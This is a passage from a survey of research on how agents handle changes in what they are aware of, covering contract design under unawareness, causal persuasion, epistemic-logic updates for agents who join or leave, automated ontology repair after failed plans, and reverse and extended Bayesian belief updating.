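Suppose that q units are worth 50q − 0.25q² to the buyer, as in one of their numerical examples, and that she considers all the unit costs she is aware of equally likely. If she is unaware that the cost could be 2.99, their formulas give a menu of two contracts: 98 units for 192, or 94 units for 188. A contractor with a unit cost of 1.99 chooses the second and makes 188 − 1.99 × 94 = 0.94. One with a cost of 0.99 chooses the first and makes 94.98. One with a cost of 2.99 would lose money on either, so he declines.

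If the contractor tells her that the cost could be 2.99, she adds a third contract of 90 units for 270. A contractor with a cost of 1.99 could make 90.90 from this new contract, so she has to raise the payment for 94 units by 90, to 278. She also has to raise the payment for 98 units by 90, or a contractor with the lowest cost would choose the contract for 94 units instead. The quantities 98 and 94 don't change, because Francetich and Schipper assume reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two old costs unchanged.

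The table gives the contractor's profit in this case and in the opposite one, in which the buyer starts out unaware of 0.99:

| Contractor's cost | Unaware of 2.99: he is silent | Unaware of 2.99: he tells her | Unaware of 0.99: he is silent | Unaware of 0.99: he tells her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 94.98 | 184.98 | 188.96 | 184.98 |
| 1.99 | 0.94 | 90.94 | 92.96 | 90.94 |
| 2.99 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

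A contractor gains from revealing the high cost whatever his own cost is, because he looks cheaper by comparison or, if his cost is 2.99, because he gets a contract at all. He loses by revealing the low cost, because a buyer who knows that a contractor might be that cheap buys less from the more expensive ones so that she can pay the cheapest a smaller rent. The cheapest contractor does better by not revealing the low cost and taking the contract meant for a cost of 1.99.

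The buyer may also ask herself why the contractor told her. If she concluded that only a contractor with a cost of 2.99 would tell her, she might offer a single contract that makes the lowest-cost contractor regret doing so. Francetich and Schipper rule this out step by step in a case with three possible costs. A contractor with a cost of 2.99 always tells her, since he would otherwise get nothing. One with a cost of 1.99 gains from telling her under any menu she might reasonably offer, so she can't exclude him either. Because she can't exclude him, the lowest-cost contractor also gains, so all three tell her.

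With more possible costs, only part of the argument holds. Contractors whose costs the buyer was unaware of always reveal them, but the others may stay silent. In an example with five possible costs, the cheapest contractor fears that the buyer will take him for one of the two most expensive. He would then make more by staying silent (278.98) than by telling her about the highest cost (277.92).

If the buyer is unaware only of low costs, nobody tells her about them. In standard models of disclosure, a buyer who hears nothing suspects that the seller is hiding something. But this buyer can't infer anything from the silence, because someone who has never thought of a cost of 0.99 doesn't notice that the contractor failed to mention it.

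Her interests differ from the contractor's. Learning that 2.99 is possible costs her an extra 90 if his cost is one of the other two. If it is 2.99, she gets a deal worth 2,205 to her that she would otherwise have missed. Francetich and Schipper also describe a procedure by Pram and Schipper for getting several parties to share what they are aware of. Each party reports to a mediator, who combines the reported possibilities and sends them back. The parties revise their reports, and this continues until nobody has anything to add. The procedure includes payments that give them an incentive to take part honestly.

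### Choosing the variables in a causal model

A sender can also mislead someone by making her aware of something true. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who can't falsify data but can decide which variables a receiver considers. Each new variable refines the receiver's ontology. For example, if she distinguished people only by education and pay, she can now also distinguish them by experience.

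Burkovskaya and Starkov represent a causal model as a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Once the receiver is aware of some variables, she sees exactly how they are correlated in the whole population. A graph is consistent with these data if it implies the same independences the data show, with or without other variables held fixed. A naive receiver accepts any consistent graph that the sender proposes. A sophisticated receiver accepts that x causes y only if x causes y in every consistent graph over the variables she knows.

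In their example, people with an MBA earn more, but the degree has no effect on pay. Ability and social skills raise both a person's pay and her chance of getting an MBA. Pay also depends on job experience, which is unrelated to whether someone has an MBA. A business school wants to convince an employee, who is a sophisticated receiver, that the degree raises pay. She knows only about MBAs and pay, and sees that they are correlated. This could mean that the degree raises pay or that well-paid people go on to get the degree.

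The school then tells the employee about experience. She sees that experience and MBAs are uncorrelated overall but correlated among people with the same pay. If experience raised pay and high pay led people to get MBAs, experience and MBAs would be correlated overall. The only graph over the three variables that fits has arrows from both MBA and experience to pay. She therefore concludes that an MBA raises pay, which is false even though every fact the school gave her is true.

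Her employer tries to correct her by telling her about ability. But MBAs and pay are still correlated among people of equal ability, because social skills affect both, so she keeps the arrow from MBA to pay. The correlation disappears only after the employer reveals social skills as well. In general, one well-chosen variable can be enough to establish a false link, but removing the link requires revealing enough variables to account for the entire correlation, however many that takes.

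Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that if y causes x, no selection of variables can convince a sophisticated receiver that x causes y. The school succeeds only because neither MBAs nor pay causes the other. If x and y are correlated and y doesn't cause x, the sender needs just one more variable to convince her, one that affects y and is uncorrelated with x. Experience is such a variable for MBAs and pay.

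The order in which senders speak matters too. Suppose a lottery awards some MBA scholarships. If the employer speaks first, he can reveal the lottery, which affects who gets an MBA but is unrelated to pay. By the same reasoning as before, the employee concludes that high pay leads to MBAs. This is also false, but it suits the employer. If the school then tells her about experience, its argument no longer works, because no graph over the four variables fits the data. One pattern requires an arrow from MBA to pay, and the other requires the reverse.

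Even the sophisticated receiver considers only graphs over the variables she knows about. If she allowed for a hidden common cause of MBAs and pay, the school's data would no longer convince her, since a hidden cause together with experience produces exactly the same pattern. A receiver who knows she may be missing variables is therefore much harder to mislead in this way, even if she doesn't know what they are.

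### Agents who join, leave or never existed

An agent's ontology may be missing another agent. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, usually assumes that all agents know about each other. It represents their beliefs with a set of possible worlds and, for each agent, arrows from every world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. An agent in a given world believes a statement if the statement is true in all the worlds that the agent's arrows lead to from that world.

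Singh and Khemani (2020), in *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems*, drop the assumption that every agent knows about every other agent. In their model, an agent is certain that another exists if every world it considers possible has at least one arrow for that other agent. If none of these worlds has one, the first agent's view of the situation does not include the second. They then define "ontological updates", which rebuild the model when an agent joins or leaves.

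Suppose three rescue vehicles are searching for survivors and one fails. To update the model, one deletes the failed vehicle's arrows and then discards every world that the remaining vehicles can no longer reach. The example has eight worlds, some of which were in the model only because the failed vehicle was uncertain about something. The other two vehicles needed these worlds to reason about its beliefs, and they no longer need them once it is gone.

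When a vehicle joins, the model keeps all its worlds and adds arrows for the newcomer between every pair of them, so the newcomer can't yet rule out any world. The other vehicles keep their beliefs about the world and gain beliefs about the newcomer. If the newcomer arrives with beliefs of its own, the model may need more worlds. For example, if each vehicle wrongly assumes that the newcomer shares its view, Singh and Khemani calculate that the number of worlds grows by a factor of at least the number of agents.

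They use the same operations to describe lies. An ordinary lie is a false statement about something that the listener already has in her model, such as a bridge player's claim to hold a certain card. An ontological lie introduces something that doesn't exist. Their example comes from the children's book *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse scares off a fox by saying that it is about to meet a gruffalo, a monster that the mouse has just invented. The model changes as follows:

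1. Make two copies of the old model, one for the real situation and one for what the fox will believe.
2. Add arrows for the gruffalo to the second copy.
3. Redirect the fox's arrows in the first copy so that they lead into the second.
4. Keep the mouse's own viewpoint in the first copy, move the fox's to the second, and discard any worlds that neither can reach.

The fox is now certain that there is a gruffalo and believes that the mouse thinks so too. The mouse knows that there isn't one and knows what the fox believes. The lie has added something to the fox's held ontology that the fox doesn't need for predicting the world. Schipper's games exclude this case because their players can overlook real moves but can't believe in imaginary ones. The exception is his sketch of players who suspect that they are missing something.

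Singh and Khemani's updates add and remove agents but not facts. This causes problems when a fact concerns a particular agent, such as whether a vehicle is damaged. If that vehicle leaves, it isn't clear what should happen to the fact or to the other agents' beliefs about it. The modeller also has to specify which worlds a new agent initially considers possible.

### Where the new possibilities come from

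In all of these models, someone must already have the larger ontology. In Schipper's games, this is the modeller, who writes down the largest tree before anyone plays. The players can't plan their own discoveries, because they would have to be aware of what they were going to discover. They also can't take actions they are unaware of. A player therefore learns of a new possibility from someone who was already aware of it, or from a chance event that the modeller put in the tree. The models explain how a possibility spreads from one agent to another, but not how anyone first thinks of it.

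In Burkovskaya and Starkov's model, the sender knows the true causal graph, so the model doesn't cover a sender who is wrong about it and might mislead the receiver by accident. The receiver also sees the exact correlations as soon as she hears of a variable, whereas in practice she would have to estimate them from limited data or trust the sender's figures.

Schipper's proof that discovery stops also assumes that awareness never shrinks. If the manager does the job herself for years, she may forget that the assistant can choose middle, then rediscover it when she delegates again and he chooses it. This cycle can repeat forever. Schipper notes that players can forget rare features of a game in inductive game theory, Kaneko and Kline's approach, which also derives players' views of a game from their experience. In causal persuasion, too, a sender can add variables to the receiver's model but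 can't make her forget any. Only Singh and Khemani's updates can remove something, which happens when an agent leaves.

Finally, Schipper assumes that by the end of each round, every player knows her own payoff, even from an outcome she couldn't have imagined at the start. He admits that this is sometimes unrealistic and gives the example of Röntgen, who discovered X-rays but didn't immediately realise that the radiation was harmful. Röntgen's ontology now included X-rays, but not the distinction between safe and dangerous doses.

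## Repairing a vocabulary after plans fail

When two agents communicate in a formal language, one may ask a question that doesn't fit the other's vocabulary, which can reveal a distinction that the vocabulary lacks. The Ontology Repair System, which McNeill and Bundy described in *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* (2007), used these questions to work out how to change its own vocabulary.

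### Signature and theory

McNeill and Bundy divide an ontology into two parts. The signature lists the predicates, the number and types of their arguments, and which types are subtypes of others. The theory contains everything the agent asserts using that signature, including rules that give the preconditions and effects of each action. Their "ontology" therefore includes the agent's beliefs, but only the signature determines what the agent can express.

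In one of their examples, a buyer wants something from a slot machine that costs £5. Suppose he believes Money(buyer, 5), meaning that he has £5. If he finds that he has only £4, he revises this assertion and keeps his signature. But if he has a £5 note and the machine takes only coins, Money(buyer, 5) is true and he still can't pay. He has to change his signature, and he could do so in several ways:

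- He could add an argument for the form of the money, as in Money(buyer, 5, note).
- He could split the predicate into Notes(buyer, 5) and Coins(buyer, 5).
- He could change a type, so that the action "insert" applies only to coins instead of to any money.

All three are refinements. McNeill, Bundy and Schorlemmer's *Dynamic Ontology Refinement* contrasts such changes with belief revision, which keeps or discards each belief whole. The buyer instead adds detail to his belief that he has £5.

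Bundy's *Towards a Theory of Ontology Repair* lists nine repair operations. Four are the three changes above and adding a precondition to a rule, another four reverse these, and the ninth reorders a predicate's arguments. Under the paper's definition of a repair, if the original ontology proves a false sentence, the repaired ontology must not prove that sentence's translation unless the translation is true.

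Adding or deleting a predicate's argument throughout a theory can cause new problems. Suppose a theory contains Money(100, dollars) and ¬Money(100, euros), where ¬ means "not". Deleting the currency turns these into Money(100) and ¬Money(100), which contradict each other. Bundy proposes a definition that would keep the first and drop the second. When adding a currency to Money(100), the old theory does not determine which currency to add. Bundy proposes reading the old sentence as "100 in some currency".

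### Diagnosing a failure from the questions before it

The Ontology Repair System works for a planning agent that depends on other agents for services such as selling tickets. It can't inspect their ontologies, but it can ask and answer specific questions. It proceeds as follows:

1. The planning agent makes a plan in which each step is a service that it believes some other agent provides.
2. It asks the provider to perform the next step. The provider may first ask questions to check its own preconditions.
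3. The planning agent answers and notes any "surprising question", meaning one that doesn't exactly match a precondition it expected.
4. If the provider performs the step, the agent moves on to the next one. If the provider refuses, the system diagnoses the mismatch, looking first at any surprising question that came just before the refusal.
5. The system repairs the planning agent's ontology, and the agent makes a new plan from its current situation.

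This continues until the agent reaches its goal or can't find a plan. The system ignores surprising questions unless a step fails, so it doesn't repair harmless mismatches.

To interpret a surprising question, it compares the question with the preconditions it expected:

| How the question differs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Same predicate, different number of arguments | Add or remove an argument |
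| Same predicate and number of arguments, different types or order | Change a type or reorder the arguments |
| A more general or more specific predicate | Replace the predicate in the precondition |
| No known relation to any expected precondition | Add a missing precondition |

If the provider asked only expected questions, one of the answers must have caused the refusal. In one test, the planning agent believed that a lift would carry only people who had no access to a floor. When the provider refused after asking about access, the system reversed this precondition, and the new plan began by granting access.

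A refusal is harder to diagnose when the provider hasn't asked any questions. The planning agent asks whether the provider can perform the service, and then whether each known precondition holds. If the provider disputes one, the system traces where the belief came from. For example, an agent that moves blocks believed that a robot arm was empty because the arm had just put down a block. The arm could hold several blocks, so the system deleted "the arm is empty" from the effects of putting one down. If the provider agrees that every known precondition holds, the rule must be missing one. Like the robot at the gate, the planning agent can't tell what is missing, so it can only stop using the rule.

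### Buying a book with four plans

McNeill's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Ontology Refinement* (2006), reports a complete run in a shopping scenario that she invented. The agent's goal is to buy Dickens's novel *Our Mutual Friend* online. It believes it must belong to a group before it can shop, and it already belongs to an academic group for artificial intelligence.

The agent's first plan is to put the book in the basket as a member of that group and then buy it. The provider asks whether the group is a shopping group and refuses the first step. The agent's signature allowed any group in this position, so the system narrows the type from "group" to "shopping group".

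The second plan begins by joining a bookshop's group. The provider refuses at once, and when the agent asks, it replies that it can't perform this service. The system deletes the belief that this provider can do so. The third plan has the same steps, but the agent contacts a different provider to join the group. The agent joins, puts the book in the basket and tries to buy it.

The agent expects a question about money(shoppingAgent, 100), but the seller asks about money(shoppingAgent, dollars, Amount), where "Amount" is a blank for the agent to fill in. The seller then refuses. The predicate is the same, but the question has an extra argument, which the system identifies as a currency and adds to the agent's signature. The fourth plan, a single step to "buy, in dollars", succeeds.

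Two of the three repairs changed the signature, and the other changed only a belief. After adding an argument to a predicate, the system also has to update every stored fact that uses it. It fills in the values it can infer from the conversation and puts placeholders in the other facts. The agent can't use facts with placeholders for planning. The inferred values can be wrong, because the seller's question shows which currency it accepts, and the agent may not have that currency. In a similar example with credit cards, McNeill and Bundy have the agent check that it can pay by card before planning to do so.

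### How many mismatches the system could repair

McNeill and Bundy first tested the program on seven ontologies. They adapted three from published ones: AKT (academic computer science), SUMO (general concepts), and PSL (manufacturing). The other four were planning scenarios with invented mismatches. The program repaired every type of mismatch they had designed it to repair, but they had picked the test cases for that purpose.

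They then looked at how often people make such changes to real ontologies. McNeill compared successive versions of AKT, SUMO and PSL, found 325 differences, and sorted them by whether the system could repair them:

| Kind of difference | Number |
|---|---|
| The system could repair it | 126 |
| The system could repair it after minor changes to the program | 21 |
| An arbitrary change, or several changes that interact | 29 |
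| Another change beyond the program's abilities | 2 |
| A change that the system's simplified language couldn't express | 85 |
| A removal, which planning failures can't reveal | 17 |
| A change to comments or formatting | 37 |
| Too little information to tell | 8 |

The system could therefore repair 38.8% of all differences. Without the last two rows, the share rises to 45.0%. Also excluding removals and changes that the simplified language couldn't express leaves 178 differences, of which the system could repair 70.8%.

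These percentages don't measure how often an agent reached its goal. McNeill ran the program on only some of the 126 cases and classified the others by comparing them with repairs the program had already made. The total also depends heavily on AKT, which supplied 229 of the differences, many of which only added a class. Of the differences in scope, the system could repair 81% in AKT, 58% in PSL and 44% in SUMO.

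Some failures involved changes a person would find trivial. One editor had renamed "R&D-INSTITUTE" to "R-and-D-INSTITUTE", and the program had no way to connect the two names. Other errors never cause a failure the system could diagnose. If a rule has an unnecessary precondition, the agent may find no plan where one exists, but any plan it does find will satisfy the provider. The agent gets no evidence of its mistake, like the assistant who never learns that the manager can extend the project.

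### Later repair systems

Bundy's group later applied repair to scientific theories, where the evidence comes from experiments. McNeill and Bundy describe a study in which physics students had to say where a ball's energy goes at the moment it hits the floor. The ball stores the energy by deforming, but the students had modelled it as a point, which can't deform. They needed a new representation of the ball before they could state the right answer.

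In *Where's My Stuff?*, Bundy (2007) applied a repair plan for inconsistent theories by hand. GALILEO, a program from Bundy's group, has several such plans, each with a pattern that triggers it and a change to make. For example, if the stars in a spiral galaxy don't orbit at the speeds a theory predicts, the program might split "matter" into visible, dark and total matter.

*Towards a Theory of Diagnosis of Faulty Ontologies* (Bundy, 2011) sketches a method of diagnosis that covers both programs. A plan amounts to a proof that certain actions will achieve the goal, so a failed plan is a proof of something false. If the rules of inference are sound, at least one of the statements that directly support a false conclusion must also be false. One can ask an "oracle" which of them is false, then ask the same about the statements that support it, and continue back to a false axiom. If the oracle's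 language can't express a statement, one has to repair the signature first.

In the Ontology Repair System, the oracle is the service provider, and a planning agent can copy an extra argument from a surprising question that the provider asks. GALILEO's oracle is the physical world, which provides only measurements, so GALILEO has to get its new concepts from its stock of repair plans.

The ABC Repair System, which Li and Bundy describe in *An overview of the ABC Repair System for Datalog-like Theories*, can repair theories beyond planning and physics. It combines belief revision and conceptual change with abduction, the search for an explanation of an observation. If a theory doesn't imply something the agent has observed, abduction can add axioms or delete preconditions until the theory implies it. The system can remove unnecessary preconditions, which the Ontology Repair System could never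 diagnose.

Recent AI agents also revise ontologies from experience. In *EvoOntology* (2026), one agent builds an ontology for answering questions about data, and another refines it using records of earlier tasks. The system keeps successive versions of the ontology, whereas McNeill and Bundy's program discarded the old version after each repair. They suggested that keeping the old version might be useful if it later proved more correct or suited a different agent.

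### Agents that adapt what they have learned

The Ontology Repair System starts with ontologies that people wrote. In *Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies*, Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2021) instead simulated agents that learn their own ontologies and then adapt them to one another. The simulated world contains objects with three to five yes-or-no properties, and each object has one correct decision, such as "hunt" or "leave". Each agent sees the correct decisions for 10%, 30% or 50% of the objects. It learns a decision tree from these and converts the tree into an ontology of classes such as "can move and has no sharp nails".

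In each of 40,000 rounds, two randomly chosen agents classify a sample of objects, and each receives a payoff equal to the number it gets right. They then compare their decisions about one random object. If they disagree, the agent with the lower payoff adapts.

Suppose two agents meet a lion. One leaves it alone because it can move and has sharp nails, while the other hunts anything with eyes. If the second agent gets the lower payoff, it asks for the definition of the first agent's class and uses that definition to split its own class "has eyes", which makes its ontology finer. It will now leave alone things that have eyes, can move and have sharp nails, and continue to hunt other things with eyes.

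Bourahla and colleagues ran 5,400 simulations with populations of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents. On average, the agents agreed in 99% of their comparisons over a whole run, and their mean accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.79. Larger populations improved more:

| Agents | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Runs in which accuracy fell (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 141 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 44 |
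| 10 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0 |

Accuracy can fall when the agent that is right about an object has the lower payoff. Suppose two agents each misclassify a different object, and the sample happens to include only the object that the second agent gets wrong, so the first agent gets the higher payoff. If they then compare decisions about the object that the first agent gets wrong, the second agent gives up its correct decision. With only two agents, neither now classifies that object correctly. In a larger population, another agent may still have the correct decision and pass it on later.

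The agents' ontologies became more similar but rarely identical. Bourahla and colleagues measured the distance between two ontologies as one minus the ratio of the number of classes with equivalent definitions to the number of classes in the larger ontology. The average distance fell from about 0.60 to 0.47, and the agents still had different ontologies at the end of 91% of runs. Two agents can make the same decision about every object while testing different properties, or the same properties in a different order. Once they agree on every decision, nothing prompts them to change further.

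The experiment covers a narrower kind of change than the Ontology Repair System does. All agents perceive the same properties correctly, and they know the possible decisions from the start. They can combine properties into new classes, but they can't acquire a new property.

### Whose vocabulary should give way

When its ontology conflicts with a service provider's, McNeill and Bundy's planning agent always changes its own. Their reason is that the agent needs something from the provider. Bundy adds that the provider is the ultimate authority on the conditions under which it will perform its service. This is a good reason to accept the provider's preconditions, but a weaker reason to accept its claims about the rest of the world. The agent nevertheless deletes a fact from its original ontology if the provider disputes it. McNeill and Bundy assume that providers are honest. A dishonest one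 could make the agent add a distinction that corresponds to nothing in the world.

A repair that suits one provider may cause trouble with the next. McNeill and Bundy say that their system reassesses what it needs for each agent it meets, and isn't meant to converge on a more correct ontology. Which ontology the planning agent needs depends on whose behaviour it has to predict. McNeill and colleagues also let the planning agent refuse to change some parts of its ontology, in which case it has to find another provider.

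Bourahla and colleagues base the decision on performance, so their method works only as well as the agents can measure performance. Accuracy fell in 84 of 1,350 runs when the payoff depended on a fifth of the objects, compared with 13 when the payoff depended on four fifths.

If two agents can translate between their ontologies, neither has to change its own, and each can keep a vocabulary that suits its other tasks and partners. In *Interaction-based ontology alignment repair with expansion and relaxation* (Euzenat, 2017), when agents fail to communicate, they repair the translation and leave their ontologies unchanged. But as Bourahla and colleagues point out, an agent may lack the concepts it needs to understand those of another agent, and then it has to extend its own ontology.

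Bundy, McNeill and their colleague Chris Walton concluded more generally from this work that representation is a "fluent", which in planning means something that can change over time, such as the position of a block. The many differences between versions of the same published ontology support this view. The Ontology Repair System only partly puts the idea into practice, because its planner treats the signature as fixed and a separate part of the program changes it between plans. The agent therefore can't plan to acquire a new predicate or predict that it will gain one from its next conversation.

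## Updating beliefs when the set of possibilities changes

An agent that gains a new possibility, whether from another agent or from a repaired vocabulary, has to decide how likely it is and what to do with its old probabilities. Conditioning can't settle this. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay fixed. If A and B are possibilities that the agent already had, P is its old belief and P⁺ is its new one, then

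P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a person believes that her milk is fresh with probability 0.6 and sour with probability 0.4, and then it occurs to her that the carton could contain oat drink. If she gives oat drink a probability of 0.1, she has 0.9 left for the other two. Reverse Bayesianism keeps their ratio at 3 to 2, so "fresh" falls to 0.54 and "sour" to 0.36. The rule gets its name because it reverses conditioning. If she later rules out oat drink, conditioning divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9, which restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

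### New results and new actions

Karni and Vierø build the list of states from the actions available to the agent and the results it can imagine. They define a state by specifying which result every action would have. Suppose a person can go to either of two cafés, and the coffee at each is good or bad. This makes 2 × 2 = 4 states, such as "good at the first, bad at the second".

If she realises that a café might also be closed, each café has three possible results and there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. These include the old four, so this is an expansion. If she instead discovers a third café, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each old state has split in two, depending on whether the third café's coffee is good, so this is a refinement. An agent that modifies itself by acquiring a new action therefore refines its whole state space, even if it learns of no new results.

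Their historical examples follow the same division. For Europeans after Columbus's voyages, syphilis was a new result of a familiar action. The nuclear chain reaction was a new action that produced electricity and explosions, both of which were already familiar.

Sometimes an agent knows about both an action and a result but thinks the action can't lead to the result. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. Discovering such a link doesn't change the state space, but states that had probability zero become possible. Since conditioning can't raise a probability of zero, Karni and Vierø use the same rule here, reducing the probabilities of the other states proportionally to make room for the newly possible ones.

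### What the rule assumes

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and it ranks lotteries over the old results as it did before. The most important assumption is awareness consistency. If two actions have the same result as each other in each new state, the agent must prefer whichever it preferred before it knew of those states.

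To see how this fixes the ratio, suppose the person with the carton can bet on its contents. One bet yields 40 units of utility if the milk is fresh, and the other yields 60 if it is sour. She is indifferent between them, because 0.6 × 40 = 0.4 × 60. Both bets yield nothing if the carton contains oat drink, so she must still be indifferent after she thinks of that possibility. Therefore P⁺(fresh) × 40 = P⁺(sour) × 60, and the ratio is again 3 to 2. Anyone who rejects the rule has to explain why a possibility in which two bets yield the same utility should affect the choice between them.

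For refinement, Karni and Vierø make a similar assumption about bets on the groups of states into which the old states have split. If E(s) is the group that comes from s, the rule becomes

P⁺(E(s)) / P⁺(E(t)) = P(s) / P(t)

The groups cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to one, as those of the old states did. Each group must therefore have the same probability as the state it came from.

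Like conditioning, the rule doesn't determine how to divide that probability within a group, which makes refinement harder than expansion. When the person adds oat drink, she has to choose only its probability, which doesn't affect the ratio of fresh to sour. When she starts to distinguish organic milk from other milk, she has to divide both the 0.6 and the 0.4, and her choices determine what she will later infer from the label. If she gives "fresh and organic" 0.3 and "sour and organic" 0.1, reading "organic" on the carton raises her probability of fresh milk to 0.75. If she swaps the two numbers, reading the label lowers it to 0.25.

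The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility gets in an expansion. Karni and Vierø correctly reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. But an ordinary Bayesian has to choose a prior only once, whereas this agent needs another probability from outside the theory after every discovery.

### When a new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now have an innocent explanation for what you saw, so an affair becomes less likely relative to a friendship, a change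 that reverse Bayesianism forbids.

Their filmgoer example shows the same effect in a refinement. Once she notices that the film's language may be easy or hard, she becomes confident that it is easy, because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. She also associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she started with 0.5 each for thriller and comedy, and now gives easy language a probability of 0.9. If she thinks an easy film is a thriller with probability 0.6 and a hard one with probability 0.3, her new probability for a thriller is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. She could not have used what she knew about the owner earlier, because she had no way to connect it with genre until she thought about language.

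The rule can also fail because the world has changed. Suppose the flatmate always replaces sour milk with oat drink and leaves fresh milk alone. When the person learns that he followed this habit last night, she should keep 0.6 for fresh milk and move the 0.4 from sour milk to oat drink. This is what Katsuno and Mendelzon call an update, in which each old state changes separately. Reverse Bayesianism suits an agent that has overlooked something about a world that stays the same. The person can still apply it to her beliefs about what the carton contained before the flatmate opened it.

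Steele and Stefánsson respond to their examples by restricting the rule so that the ratio of A to B must stay fixed only if the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. This holds if both are incompatible with all the new propositions, or if their ratio, given that at least one new proposition is true, equals the old ratio. The restricted rule barely constrains beliefs in the film example. If "easy" and "hard" are the new propositions, one of them is certain to be true, so the second condition requires only that the ratio stay fixed if it does stay fixed.

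Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no restriction of this kind can work, and compares two cases. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign probability 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Since you know of only one tenant, you also assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". You then realise there might be another tenant. Under the unrestricted rule, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, so the other tenant gets probability zero. The restricted rule fixes only the ratio of Bob to the landlord, since neither is the other tenant. You can then assign 0.4 each to Bob and the landlord and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

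In the second case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 each to heads, tails and "the lion lands face up". Then you find out that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule fixes the ratio of heads to lion, just as it fixed the ratio of the landlord to Bob. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, heads falls to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6, which is absurd for a fair coin. The probability for Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion:

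| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not in the model |
| Reasonable for the singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reasonable for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The old probabilities and the logical relations between the propositions are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these can't give both answers. The cases differ in what you know about how the outcome comes about. The picture on a coin doesn't affect which side lands up, but an extra tenant is another person who might be singing.

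Mahtani acknowledges that Steele and Stefánsson's account isn't designed for these cases. They treat a mixture of expansion and refinement as two separate steps, but she argues that these cases don't divide that way. Adding the other tenant refines "a tenant" and at the same time expands the list "landlord, Bob".

Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you had visited Bob's home many times, you would be astonished to find another tenant there, but on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation you would be only mildly surprised. She suggests that you had some credence in the other tenant all along, and that ordinary conditioning can then explain how your beliefs change if new evidence makes you think of the other tenant. She makes an exception for radically new concepts. Her explanation also doesn't apply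 to an agent that consists only of a state space and a probability distribution, because such an agent has no hidden attitudes.

Other philosophers have drawn different conclusions:

- Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages. The agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs. He argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first stage before anyone can state a rule for the second.
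- De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism and its catch-all propositions. She treats all growth in awareness as refinement, in which the agent learns to tell apart what it had previously lumped together.
- Pettigrew asks whether the standard arguments for conditioning also yield a rule for growing awareness. They agree about new evidence, but they support different rules for new possibilities, and he concludes that rationality constrains this kind of change much less.

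### Extending a belief before conditioning it

An agent often becomes aware of a possibility and learns something about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) separates the two with a rule called extended Bayesianism. The agent first extends its old belief to the richer set of events without changing any old probability, and then conditions on what it has learned.

His example is a patient who might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the test results rule out C2. The patient had no probability for C2, so he can't simply condition. He proceeds as follows:

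1. He divides the 1/4 for C between the variants, say 1/8 each.
2. He removes C2 and divides the other probabilities by the remaining 7/8. This gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

He could have divided C's probability differently. The more of it he gives to C2, the more A gains when he removes C2, so A's probability can end up anywhere from 1/2 to almost 2/3. But A stays twice as likely as B, because the doctor's news doesn't contradict any part of either.

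Nobody can observe the belief in step 1, and the patient may never consciously form it, but Piermont proves that one can test the rule by looking only at the beliefs before and after. If the old evidence didn't make the news impossible, the rule amounts to two conditions: anything that had probability zero must keep it, and an event that is wholly compatible with the news can't become less likely relative to any other old event. If the patient came to think C more likely relative to A than before, he would have broken the rule, however he divided C.

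Extended Bayesianism reduces to ordinary conditioning when awareness doesn't grow. For refinements, it reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the agent learns nothing. Piermont also shows what happens when an agent's awareness grows several times. If each update follows the rule and nothing the agent learns was impossible under its earlier beliefs, all its successive beliefs can be derived by conditioning a single belief over the final, finest set of events. In hindsight, the agent looks like an ordinary Bayesian who had that belief from the start, although it couldn't have formed it then.

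The rule barely constrains an agent's beliefs when she learns about an entirely new dimension. Suppose the filmgoer gives thriller and comedy 0.5 each, then discovers the distinction between easy and hard language and learns that the film is easy. She first has to split each genre into easy and hard. If she gives "easy thriller" 0.4 and "easy comedy" 0.1, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8. If she swaps those numbers, it falls to 0.2. The rule allows both because each old possibility is partly compatible with the news and partly not. It requires only that possibilities with probability zero stay at zero. Piermont likens such discoveries to paradigm shifts and thinks the rule should not constrain the agent's response to them, since nothing in her old beliefs bears on them.

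### Deciding what a new word refers to

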